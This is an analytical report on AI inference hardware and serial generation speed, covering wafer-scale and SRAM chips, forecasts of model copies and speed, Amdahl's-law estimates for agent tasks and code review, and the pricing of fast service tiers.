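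| Model | Weights | Rubin GPUs | Cerebras wafers | LP30 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 GB | 1 | 1 | 62 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 GB | 1 | 2 | 140 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 GB | 3 | 16 | 1,342 |

The key-value caches also take up memory. One copy of Mistral Large 2 with a context of 100,000 tokens has a 36 GB cache, which would fill four-fifths of a wafer's memory. Mixture-of-experts models also have less of an advantage on SRAM systems. A GPU saves a lot of time by reading only the experts in use, but an SRAM system still has to store all of them because the next token may use any of them.

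In return, SRAM is fast. The wafer in Cerebras's CS-3 system reads 21.6 petabytes per second, about 6,500 times as much as an H100. At that rate, reading as many bytes as Llama 3 70B occupies at 16 bits would take 6.5 microseconds, compared with 42.4 milliseconds on the H100. If reading were the only limit, one copy of the model could generate about 150,000 tokens per second. But in the test that Gwern discussed, Cerebras hardware ran a model of this size at a hundredth of that speed, 1,500 tokens per second.

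The layout of the model accounts for some of this gap. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes how Cerebras spreads large models across several wafers in sequence, an arrangement known as pipelining. The first wafer holds the first layers and passes its results to the second, and so on. If each layer also has its own region within a wafer, a copy of the model can use only that region's share of the bandwidth at any moment. Reading a wafer's whole memory takes 2 microseconds (44 GB ÷ 21.6 petabytes per second), and reading a full region takes just as long because its bandwidth is proportional to its memory. A model with 80 layers would then spend about 160 microseconds per token on reading alone, limiting it to about 6,100 tokens per second. Arithmetic and moving results across the wafer presumably take up most of the remaining time.

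Er attributes the wafer's advantage to memory bandwidth, while Erdil puts more weight on delays between chips. A wafer eases both limits. Running Llama 3 70B on a group of GPUs requires 160 to 320 exchanges between chips per token, depending on how the operator divides the model. On four wafers, each token requires only four transfers between wafers, including the return to the first, and each transfer takes about 5 microseconds on the CS-3.

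Groq's chips are much smaller, so they depend more heavily on pipelining. A rack of 256 LP30s has 40 petabytes per second of bandwidth, or about 156 terabytes per second per chip, and a signal takes 350 nanoseconds to pass between chips. With these values, Erdil's simple formula gives a best group size of two or three chips for 8-bit Llama 3 70B, but it takes 140 chips to hold the weights. The operator can therefore arrange the chips in a long line of small groups, each holding a layer or two. A rough calculation for this arrangement, including the hops between groups, gives about 3,000 tokens per second. The simple formula gives 308 for the same model on H100s.

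The Groq design also removes a source of delay within each chip. The chip has no caches and no circuits that predict the next instruction, so the compiler can work out in advance what every part will do in each clock cycle. This fixed schedule should avoid much of the waiting for confirmation that Taneja and colleagues found between GPUs, because it sets when data will reach each chip.

Cerebras's newer system, the CS-4, speeds up most parts of the system together. Each wafer has twice the arithmetic power, memory bandwidth and on-chip communication bandwidth of its predecessor, and the delay for leaving a wafer falls from 5 microseconds to as little as 2. Cerebras says the CS-4 is up to twice as fast. Doubling the bandwidth alone would achieve much less. In Erdil's formula for H100s, it adds 31% to speed. Benzinga's *NVDA Rival Cerebras Unveils New AI System* (2026) reports that the silicon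 is the same 5-nanometre design as before. Cerebras attributes the gain to a power system that delivers twice as much power to the wafer, which lets it run at a higher clock frequency.

Each wafer still holds 44 GB, so a model needs as many wafers as before. Cerebras says clusters of CS-4s can support models with more than 50 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a model with 50 trillion weights would need about 1,140 wafers, or 380 three-wafer racks.

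### How fast the SRAM chips run in practice

Working SRAM systems run several times faster than ordinary cloud services, but almost every comparison has a weakness. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, deployed a 32-billion-weight reasoning model on Cerebras wafers and report about 2,000 tokens per second per request, compared with a nominal 200 from a typical cloud provider. At those speeds, a 32,000-token answer, which they call common for hard proofs and coding problems, takes 16 seconds instead of 160. Their system also uses speculative decoding, so the wafer may account for only part of the tenfold gain, and their university is one of Cerebras's largest customers.

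The best independent figure is for Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, the rack of 256 LP30 chips. Artificial Analysis measured it at 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens. The next-fastest public service ran the same model at 870 tokens per second. NVIDIA (2026) announced the result in August, along with the start of full production, and claimed that the rack responds four times faster than the nearest alternative.

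That ratio overstates the rack's advantage, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis tested the rack on a private service that handled one request at a time, while the competing services were public and shared among many customers. The measurement shows how fast the hardware can run one copy, but the ratio compares one system at its fastest with others at their everyday speed. Nvidia also showed 10,996 tokens per second on stage, a figure its own speaker described as self-reported.

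Even 3,431 tokens per second is more than the 2,000 that Davies and colleagues thought hardware could deliver to a single user. Their estimate was for Llama 3 70B, which is more than twice as large as Gemma 4 31B, with a short context. Gemma 4 31B is small enough to fit in one LPX rack. Models with a trillion weights would need several racks, and Nvidia's presentation did not cover them.

Cerebras reports that in its own test, the CS-4 generated more than 4,400 tokens per second per user on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and was up to 30 times faster than GPUs. A thirtyfold lead implies that the GPUs produced about 147 tokens per second, but in NVIDIA's record, eight Blackwell GPUs ran the larger Llama 4 Maverick at more than 1,000. The models differ, so these results don't give an exact ratio, but they suggest that the CS-4's lead over GPUs tuned for speed is much smaller than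 30 times.

### OpenAI's Ultrafast tier

Until 2026, the fastest services mostly ran open models smaller than the leading commercial ones. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), published on 13 August, announced a service tier that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's most capable model, on Cerebras hardware. It generates up to 750 tokens per second, which OpenAI says is up to 14 times the speed of standard processing. The tier began as a limited preview for selected customers.

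If the two maximum figures describe the same conditions, standard processing ran at about 54 tokens per second, close to the ceiling of 50 that Erdil calculated for the GPUs of early 2024. Chips had improved since then, but users of the standard service gained little speed. OpenAI may have used the improvement to run a larger model or more copies per chip.

Operators choose their standard speed, so the factor of 14 doesn't measure the wafer's advantage over the fastest possible GPU service. Er's comparison with two Anthropic models shows how much that choice can matter. By her figures, Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 but only 5 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in Fast mode, which implies about 68 and 150 tokens per second for those models. Er works for Cerebras, and she compared Ultrafast's advertised maximum speed with speeds Artificial Analysis reported for the other two.

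OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders can't calculate how many wafers each installation needs. The model runs at half the speed that Cerebras hardware reached the year before on a model with 70 billion weights.

### Reading on one chip and writing on another

Because prefill depends on arithmetic and decode on memory access, the two phases suit different chips. Several companies now combine GPUs, which provide arithmetic power cheaply, with SRAM chips in one system. The GPUs process the prompts, so the more expensive SRAM chips can be used for decode.

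On 1 December 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a system of this kind. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks, which contain Blackwell-generation GPUs, read the prompt, and Cerebras CS-3 systems write the answer. A request passes through the system as follows:

1. Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source scheduling software, assigns the request to a set of GPUs, taking into account where the system already has useful cached results.
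2. The GPUs process the prompt and build its key-value cache.
3. A Cerebras program on the GPUs copies the cache over the network into the memory of the Cerebras systems.
4. The wafers use the cache to write the answer, one token after another.

The copying in step 3 adds to the wait for the first token. A CS-3 can take in 1.2 terabits, or 150 gigabytes, per second. At that rate, the 36 GB cache of Mistral Large 2 at 100,000 tokens would take about a quarter of a second to reach a single system, and the smaller cache of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 0.04 seconds. Several systems could split the transfer, since each needs only the cache for its own layers.

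The split does little to increase serial speed once the answer has started, because the same wafers generate the tokens as before. But the wafers can now be used entirely for generating tokens, so they can serve more copies. Amazon made this argument in March for its own combination of Trainium chips and CS-3s, promising much higher capacity because the CS-3s would only decode. Cerebras and Nvidia likewise promise more throughput per megawatt in their announcement, but give no speed for the combined system. They expected to offer it through Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026, and Cerebras plans to extend it to Vera Rubin racks and to its own CS-4 and CS-5 systems in 2027. AMD (2026) announced a similar partnership with Cerebras in July, with AMD's Helios racks in the role of the GPUs.

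Nvidia's own Groq-based product divides the work more finely. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's technical description, Rubin GPUs process the prompt and continue to handle attention while the model generates output. The LPX rack handles the feedforward blocks during generation, including the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia says the two kinds of chip jointly compute every layer for every output token.

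This division suits the two kinds of memory. The key-value caches grow with the context and the number of copies, so they belong in the GPUs' large HBM. The feedforward weights have a fixed size, so a limited amount of SRAM can serve many users. Sending intermediate results from the GPUs to the LPX rack and back in every layer is a drawback, whereas the Cerebras design moves the cache only once, before writing begins.

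The speed Nvidia is aiming for leaves little time for these trips. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) reports a target of up to 1,500 tokens per second for agents that communicate with each other. At that rate, a model with 80 layers has about 8 microseconds per layer for attention, the feedforward block and both trips. If each trip took 2.5 microseconds, as a small exchange on an H100 server does, the two trips would take more than half of that time.

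Nvidia also claims that the combination delivers up to 35 times as much throughput per megawatt as its Blackwell-generation GB200 racks, at 400 tokens per second for each user. The lead would be smaller at a slower speed per user. As a GPU rack approaches its highest serial speed, it can serve fewer copies at once, so its throughput falls sharply. At that point, a system with a higher top speed can have a very large lead in throughput, even if its copies could run only a few times faster.

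### Chips built for one model

The Exstill processor, which Manohararajah and Thangarasa proposed in November 2026, can run only one model architecture, meaning one particular arrangement of layers and operations. Because its circuits implement that architecture, it has no programs to start and no instructions to decode. It also keeps the weights and all its users' key-value caches on the chip. The weights can be replaced, so the design is less extreme than the machine the engineer on LessWrong sketched, which has a separate multiplying circuit for every weight.

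The case for such a chip is based on a calculation of wasted energy. Manohararajah and Thangarasa designed a standard arithmetic circuit in detail, simulated it on data from a real model, and found that the arithmetic for one token of Qwen3-1.7B needs at least 0.89 millijoules. Their B300 used 994 millijoules per token when it served one user, more than 1,100 times as much. A chip that drew the same power but spent all of it on arithmetic would finish the token in 1.9 microseconds instead of 2.15 milliseconds.

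They then had a program search more than ten million combinations of chip and model. A design for the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B came within a factor of 3.4 of the minimum energy but had room for only one conversation of 16,000 tokens. When the program could also change the model's architecture without changing the quality of its predictions, it found a design with room for twelve. Each of the twelve copies would run at 19,921 tokens per second. A second design, for a model with 4 billion weights, would run four copies at 13,998 tokens per second each.

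No one has manufactured either Exstill chip, so their speeds in the proposal are estimates from detailed circuit designs. The speeds and energy use of the B300 are measurements, as are the models' scores on public benchmarks. The gains from pairing an Exstill chip with a large model on GPUs come from simulations that combine these estimates and measurements.

The headline comparison also uses conditions that favour the new design. Manohararajah and Thangarasa say it is 110 times as fast as a B300 when each chip has twelve users. A B300 with a single user produces 445 tokens per second, which reduces the ratio to about 45. They also estimate that carefully tuned software on the B300 would cut their ratios by about half. The finished chip would then be roughly 20 times as fast in serial speed, if it performed as designed. They did not measure other specialised chips.

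Models of 1.7 or 4 billion weights are far too small to replace a leading commercial model, so the proposal is to use the chip for supporting jobs, such as making the guesses for speculative decoding while the large model stays on its GPUs. In the earlier example, where Llama 3 8B made five guesses at a time for Llama 3 70B on GPUs, making the guesses took more than half of each 9.45-millisecond round. A chip that needed 50 microseconds per guess would shorten the round to about 4.5 milliseconds. If the large model still accepted 80% of the guesses, and the link between the chips added no delay, the pair's speed would rise from 390 to about 820 tokens per second.

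Faster guesses help only up to a point. If the large model accepts a fraction *a* of the small model's guesses, each pass of the large model yields at most 1/(1 − *a*) tokens on average, however many guesses the small model makes. At 80% acceptance, the limit is five tokens. The proposal reports simulated gains of up to 6.6 times, which by this formula would require the large model to accept at least 85% of the guesses.

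An Exstill chip needs only new weights to run a retrained model with the same architecture, and the developers trained separate versions for guessing, safety screening, tool use and financial reasoning. A different architecture needs a new chip. Even going from 1.7 to 4 billion weights required a second design, with about 30% more silicon. Switching from ordinary attention to the compressed form in DeepSeek-V3 would be routine on a GPU, but an owner of Exstill chips would have to keep the old architecture or replace the hardware.

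## What faster chips and more copies do for finished work

An owner with a fixed stock of chips can run a few fast copies of a model or many slower ones. Erdil's fuller model gives two settings for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open model, on H100s with 8-bit weights and speculative decoding. In the setting he expects commercial providers to choose, 8 chips serve 58 copies at 61 tokens per second each. In the other, which ignores cost, 48 chips serve one copy at 122 tokens per second. The table applies both settings to 8,000 chips that rent for $2 per hour each.

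| Setting | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Total tokens per second | Rent per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips for 58 copies | 58,000 | 61 | 3.5 million | $1.31 |
| 48 chips for one copy | 167 | 122 | 20,000 | $219 |

Doubling the speed of each copy costs the owner 99.7% of the copies and 99.4% of the total output.

The fast setting is an extreme, and many settings lie between it and the other one. A group of 48 chips could serve several copies at close to top speed, because the chips read the weights once for all the copies. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's B300 test showed the same effect on a single chip.

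In *What will GPT 2030 look like?* (2023), machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected to lose much less total output when trading copies for speed. By his rule, an owner can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times as fast. The rule treats a matrix multiplication as a block with three dimensions, two for the grid of weights and one for the batch. Cutting each dimension into k parts gives k³ smaller blocks, one per chip. Each chip then does 1/k³ of the arithmetic, but the data it has to read and send shrinks only by a factor of k², because that data corresponds to the faces of the block. If reading and sending data limits the speed, the work finishes k² times sooner on k³ times as many chips, so each token takes k times as much chip time.

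Under this rule, doubling the speed would reduce the number of copies the owner can run from 58,000 to about 20,500. The rule fails because it ignores the fixed delay in every exchange between chips. Erdil built his model partly to explain why providers don't offer the speeds the rule implies.

### Forecasts of speed and copies

Steinhardt used the rule to forecast what a leading language model would be like in 2030. He assumed that humans think at 380 words per minute, or about 8 tokens per second. His median forecast was a model that runs at 5 times human speed, with a range from half to 20 times human speed. A company able to train such a model would have enough chips to run 1.8 million copies of it. With k = 5, the company could make each copy 25 times faster, or 125 times human speed.

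Steinhardt writes that 360,000 copies, a fifth of the original 1.8 million, could run at that higher speed. But under his own rule, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 slower ones, which would leave only 14,400. Together, they would do a fifth as much work as the original 1.8 million in the same time.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a similar estimate for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. He imagined 1,000 specialised chips, each as large as 60 H100s, running a model with 10 trillion weights. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Running each copy 30 times faster would therefore cut total output by 93%, whereas in Erdil's figures doubling the speed cuts it by 99.4%.

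Dean's result is so favourable because he assumes that the links between chips add no significant delay. His model has 250 layers. If each layer needs two exchanges of 2.5 microseconds, the time Wang and colleagues measured on an H100 server, the exchanges alone take 1.25 milliseconds per token. Without speculative decoding, no copy could run faster than 800 tokens per second, however fast its memory was.

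Dean chose settings between the extremes for the scenario. The table compares these settings and Steinhardt's forecasts with the speeds OpenAI offered in August 2026. All the multiples are relative to Steinhardt's figure for human thinking speed.

| Forecast or service | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speed | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2030, default | 42 | 5 | 1.8 million |
| Forecast for 2030, sped up | 1,040 | 125 | 14,400 |
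| Forecast for early 2027 | 230 | 28 | 300,000 |
| Forecast for late 2027 | 430 | 52 | 600,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 6 | not published |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 | not published |

The standard service had already passed Steinhardt's default for 2030, and Ultrafast had passed the speed Dean expected at the end of 2027. But Dean was forecasting the average speed of hundreds of thousands of copies inside one company, while only selected customers had Ultrafast. Part of the increase he forecast comes from shrinking the model from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027. His summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human speed, a higher figure than the one in his detailed table.

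These multiples of human speed depend heavily on how human thinking is measured. The study behind Steinhardt's 380 words per minute found that people think in brief fragments rather than full sentences. Written out in full, the same thoughts come to about 4,200 words per minute. By that measure, standard GPT-5.6 Sol runs at a little over half of human speed, and Ultrafast runs at about 8 times human speed. Steinhardt also warned against picturing such a model as a sped-up person, since it would fail at some tasks people find easy.

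The world's stock of computing power has so far grown faster than the 2.25 times per year that Dean forecast. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Capacity for running agents, which carry out a task over many steps, grew 4.6 times. Growth in total capacity does not show how owners divided it between faster copies and more copies.

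### Amdahl's law

Faster chips shorten a job only to the extent that the job consists of work the chips do. Amdahl's law gives the size of the effect. If a fraction f of the original time goes to work that becomes s times faster, and the rest stays as it was, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

In Amdahl's law, as Sotala states it, s is the number of processors and f is the fraction of a program that they can share. The law also applies to a single copy that writes s times faster. However large s is, the whole job speeds up by a factor of no more than 1/(1 − f).

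Cerebras has published one result to which the law can be applied. On 31 July 2026, the company ran GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge-work tasks, at both standard and Ultrafast speed. Both runs used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with reasoning set to medium. Er reports that Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times faster with no loss of quality.

With OpenAI's maximum of s = 14 and a total speed-up of 5.6, the law gives f = 0.885. In a task that took 100 minutes at standard speed, generating tokens would have taken 88.5 minutes, and everything else, such as running programs and opening files, would have taken 11.5. Ultrafast cuts the 88.5 minutes to 6.3, so the whole task takes just under 18 minutes. If generating tokens took no time, the task would still take 11.5 minutes, a speed-up of 8.7.

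Almost two-thirds of the remaining 18 minutes is time that the chips don't affect, so doubling token speed again, to 1,500 per second, would save only about 3 minutes.

The actual gain in token speed may have been smaller, though. If so, generation must have taken a larger share of the original time for the result to be the same, and faster chips could still achieve more.

| Actual gain in token speed | Share of original time spent generating | Speed-up if tokens took no time |
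|---|---|---|
| 14 times | 88% | 8.7 times |
| 10 times | 91% | 11.5 times |
| 8 times | 94% | 16 times |
| 5.6 times | 100% | no limit |

The calculation also assumes that the model wrote about the same number of tokens in both runs. Cerebras, which sells the faster hardware, ran the test, and Er doesn't report the number of tasks or their times. But the test used the same model and agent in both runs, so it measures the hardware's effect more cleanly than most comparisons do.

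A benchmark is also close to the best case for faster chips, because the model doesn't have to wait for a customer's reply or a manager's approval. If generating tokens took 30% of a job's time, the same fourteenfold gain would make the whole job only 1.4 times as fast.

### A comparison that mixes hardware and models

Er's other timing is harder to interpret. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that usually require doctoral-level knowledge. Sol finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long. Er says their accuracy was comparable.

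The two runs used different models and different agents (Codex and Claude Code), on different days. A model that reasons at greater length takes longer on any chip, so the ratio of seven reflects differences in both the models and the hardware.

If each model answered one question at a time and spent the whole run generating tokens, Sol would have written about 12,000 tokens per question at 750 tokens per second. Fable 5 would have written about 7,700 at the 68 tokens per second implied by Er's comparison of the two. Sol would then have generated tokens eleven times as fast but finished only seven times as fast, because it wrote more. But Er doesn't say how many tokens the models wrote or how many questions they worked on at once, so other explanations fit the times equally well. Cerebras could have isolated the effect of the hardware by also running Sol at standard speed, as it did on GDPval.

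The exam can also be finished quickly without fast chips. No question depends on the answer to another, so many copies can divide the questions among them. If Fable 5 did answer one question at a time, 100 copies at the same speed would have needed about 47 minutes, far less than one copy on Ultrafast, provided that no single question took much longer than average.

More copies can also be useful when they don't finish a job sooner. Sotala cites computer scientist John Gustafson's reply to Amdahl's law, which observed that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems. The part of the work that can be divided grows, while the part that must run in sequence stays about the same. An owner of 100 copies might have several copies answer each question and then compare the results, getting better answers in the same time.

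### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Real projects are rarely as easy to divide as an exam, but some come close. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to move Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The work took 11 days. Sumner discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Anthropic owns Bun and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so this is Anthropic's account of its own model.

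The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the work among 64 copies of Claude, with 16 in each of four separate working versions of the code. He barred them from running slow commands, including Rust's build tool. This removed waits that faster token generation could not have shortened. The copies translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and every change went through two further reviews meant to find faults. The new program didn't compile at first, and Claude fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours, working on one unit of the program at a time.

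One copy working at the same pace would have needed about four months for the translation. At 14 times that speed, the largest speedup OpenAI claims for Ultrafast, it would have needed about nine days, more than four times as long as the 64 copies took.

The task divided easily because the old program already specified what every part of the new one had to do. A copy could translate one file without waiting for another copy to make a design decision. Checking was also largely automatic. Sumner, quoted on Willison's blog about programming with AI (2026), says Bun's test suite had a million assertions and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. A team designing a new program has no existing program to follow and no complete set of tests.

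Amdahl's law applies even here. Translating the code and fixing the compiler errors took about two and a half of the 11 days. If Claude had done both instantly, the project would still have taken about eight and a half days, an overall speed-up of 1.3 times. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work by hand, reading the output for problems and telling Claude how to change the process.

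Releasing the new version took longer than writing it. Sumner says Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the Rust version since 17 June. When Willison checked on 19 July, Bun's latest full release on GitHub was still the one from 12 May.

### Code that waits for people

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares how much code developers write with how much they release when they use AI coding tools. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matches those who adopted the tools with similar developers who hadn't. Commits, the individual changes that a developer saves to a project, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

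Lines of code grew the most, by as much as 741% according to Quartz (2026), but much less of the gain reached users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* puts the increase at 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Demirer and his colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, meaning that the slowest human steps between writing and release hold back the whole process.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much time those steps take. If 180% more commits means developers write code 2.8 times as fast, and releases come 1.3 times as fast, then writing code accounted for about 36% of the original time. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. This treats counts of output as speeds, which isn't quite right, because developers with AI tools may make smaller commits or start projects they never meant to release.

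*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines one of these human steps, code review, at a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers there submit code as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before the company merges them into its software. The share of pull requests written by AI rose to about 90%, and the total number grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025. The pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so each reviewer's load doubled.

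The company relied more on AI review and less on human review, rather than reviewing faster. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Some evidence suggests that quality held up. The number of changes each developer later had to undo grew 1.4-fold, while pull requests grew 1.8-fold over the same comparison.

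When the study compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those written by AI took 22% longer from start to finish and drew about 9% more comments from people. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from each of the five agents it examined were merged faster, on average, than human ones, but it didn't hold author and size constant in the same way. It also suggests that developers may give simpler tasks to Codex, the agent whose work was merged fastest. The company study is therefore better evidence on whether AI-written code takes longer to review than similar human code.

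Reviewers elsewhere have also been checking code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects from early 2024. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every kind of pull request, whether or not AI had written it. AI-written pull requests were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to get any human review, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor.

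None of these studies tested faster chips, but they suggest that if a company's human reviewers are already the slowest step, faster agents will mostly lengthen the queue of code waiting for review. The company can remove that queue by having AI review the code too, since AI reviewers run on the same chips as AI writers, but it then has to accept code that no person has read.

### Where serial speed decides

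Extra copies help little when each step depends on the result of the one before and the answer is needed soon. OpenAI gives the example of incident response by its own engineering teams. When a system fails, an engineer forms a theory about the cause, checks it against the logs and uses the result to choose the next check. Many copies could read different logs at once, but they can't start the fifth check before the fourth has finished. If the model has to write 30,000 tokens in sequence, this takes over nine minutes at 54 tokens per second and 40 seconds at 750. OpenAI's engineers still make the judgments and deploy the fix, so their time also limits how quickly an incident is resolved.

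Trading is similar, because a signal loses value once other traders have acted on it. OpenAI suggests using Ultrafast to analyse market signals and suspicious transactions while conditions are still changing. The trading firm Jane Street was an early customer, but OpenAI quotes it praising Ultrafast for developers working alongside AI models, not for trading. Spoken customer service also depends on serial speed, since callers notice pauses.

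A faster copy of a model can also save the people working with it some time. Er quotes an OpenAI researcher who used to wait a couple of minutes for a task that now finishes before he can turn to something else. Someone supervising ten slow copies has to remember where each one left off. Er recommends fast processing for the few problems that deserve full attention and standard processing for routine tasks that can run side by side.

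Research that relies on experiments gains less. OpenAI says its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast is beginning to allow several rounds in one working day. This is possible only if the model's writing and searching took up much of the night. If the model instead needed one hour to prepare an experiment that then ran for ten, making the model 14 times faster would shorten the cycle from 11 hours to just over 10.

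Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* sets out one of the main disputes over the scenario, which is whether this limit would hold back AI research. Sceptics say computing power for experiments limits research, so faster or more numerous AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. The scenario's defenders reply that better researchers would get more out of each experiment. They note that about half of AI's gains since 2020 came from better algorithms rather than more computing power. The sceptics answer that researchers needed experiments to find those algorithms too.

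Dean's own figures show how much the defenders have to explain. In his forecast, the leading company uses only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers in late 2027, and 35% for their experiments. He kept the first share at 6% because the company would then have plenty of research labour but too few chips for its experiments. During 2027, computing power for experiments grows about fivefold but the rate of progress grows 500-fold, so each unit of that computing power would have to produce roughly 90 times as much progress as at the start of the year. Faster copies alone couldn't achieve this, since thinking longer about the same results doesn't produce new ones. The forecast depends on the AI researchers also becoming far more capable.

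Steinhardt expected mathematics to gain the most from fast copies, because a proof requires no experiments and a computer can check it. In other fields, he thought people would still have to steer the work. He roughly guessed that a model in 2030 could do what would take a person several days before it needed correcting. If that means three eight-hour days, a person would have to correct a model running at 5 times human speed about every five hours, and one running at 125 times human speed about every 12 minutes.

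## Who pays for speed and who decides on access

A group of chips costs the same to rent whether it serves one copy or fifty, so the cost of a token depends on how many copies share the group:

chip time per token = number of chips × time per token ÷ number of copies

Fast tokens cost more because, with limited bandwidth between chips, a provider has to run fewer copies of the model on each group of chips to produce them. Erdil's simple formula ignores that limit, and in it the fastest token uses only about three times as much chip time as the cheapest one.

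On real links between chips, each extra copy in the batch slows all the others, so a provider that wants more speed has to shrink the batch, which leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. In Erdil's fuller model, doubling the speed of Llama 3.1 405B therefore raised the rent per token about 167-fold instead of tripling it.

### Prices of the fast tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell individual models at more than one speed. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Fast mode* describes the faster version as the same model in "a faster inference configuration", with no change in ability. A page of the same title in the guide to the company's coding agent adds that this configuration puts speed ahead of cost efficiency. This is consistent with using smaller batches, though neither page gives batch sizes.

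The table shows prices per million output tokens. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, and those for GPT-5.5 from Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.5 as Agentic AI Race Turns Into a Weekly Sprint*. The rest come from the developers' own pages, including OpenAI's *Fast mode*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column shows how steeply price rises with speed, expressed as an exponent. At a value of 1, tokens generated twice as fast would cost twice as much.

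| Model | Speed-up (maximum) | Standard price | Fast price | Price multiple | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | $25 | $150 | 6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5 | – | – | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.5 | $20 | $40 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.5 | $40 | $80 | 2 | 0.8 |

In the first half of 2026, price rose roughly with the square of speed or a little faster. By autumn, both companies charged twice as much for up to 2.5 times the speed, so price rose more slowly than speed. But the speed-ups are maximums, and if a customer got only 1.5 times the speed for twice the price, price would be rising with speed to the power of 1.7.

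Anthropic's premium fell from sixfold to twofold while the advertised speed-up stayed the same. It is unclear from the prices whether fast tokens became cheaper to produce or the company accepted a smaller margin. Both companies' fast tiers are still much slower than the fastest hardware allows. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the standard speed of Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second, so its fast mode would reach about 132. GPT-5.6 Sol would reach about 135, compared with up to 750 on Ultrafast. OpenAI gave no price for Ultrafast when it announced the preview.

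Discounts for slow service widen the price range. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists two tiers, Batch and Flex, at half the standard rate, so a million output tokens from the model can cost $25, $50 or $100. Prices in an older list, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, vary more, from $12.50 for batch processing to $150 for fast mode on a single model.

The current premium for speed is small for someone waiting for an answer. In the earlier outage example, an engineer waited over nine minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol to write 30,000 tokens at standard speed, which cost $0.60. At the full fast speed, the same tokens take 3.7 minutes and cost $1.20. The extra $0.60 saves more than five minutes. That is about $6.50 per hour saved, far below an engineer's pay.

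Fast speed is less worthwhile when nobody is waiting for the result. One copy of GPT-5.6 Sol writing continuously produces about $3.90 worth of tokens per hour at standard speed and $19.40 at fast speed, because it writes 2.5 times as many tokens at twice the price per token. An owner who only needs the work done by morning could run two or three standard copies side by side and pay half as much for the same output. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick revisions, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks.

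A user who switches to fast mode in mid-conversation pays the full input price for the whole context again, because Claude's standard and fast modes use separate caches of the text the model has already read. For Claude Fable 5.2 with 500,000 tokens of context, that costs $8, compared with 10 cents to reread the same text from the cache at standard speed.

### How much customers value speed

Erdil estimated the value of speed from the speeds that providers chose to offer in 2024. He assumed that a token's value to a customer is proportional to the speed at which it is generated, raised to some power α, and that customers buy the speed that gives them the most value per dollar. Under these assumptions, providers choose the speed at which one more percent of speed raises the cost of a token by α percent. Below that speed, going faster raises value by a larger percentage than cost, and above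 it by a smaller one.

Erdil writes that he needed an α of about 3 to match the data, but the caption of the table he built on this estimate gives 4. Doubling the speed of a token would make it 8 times as valuable at an α of 3 and 16 times as valuable at 4. Either value of α depends on his cost model being right, because he inferred customers' preferences from providers' costs rather than observing customers choose between speeds.

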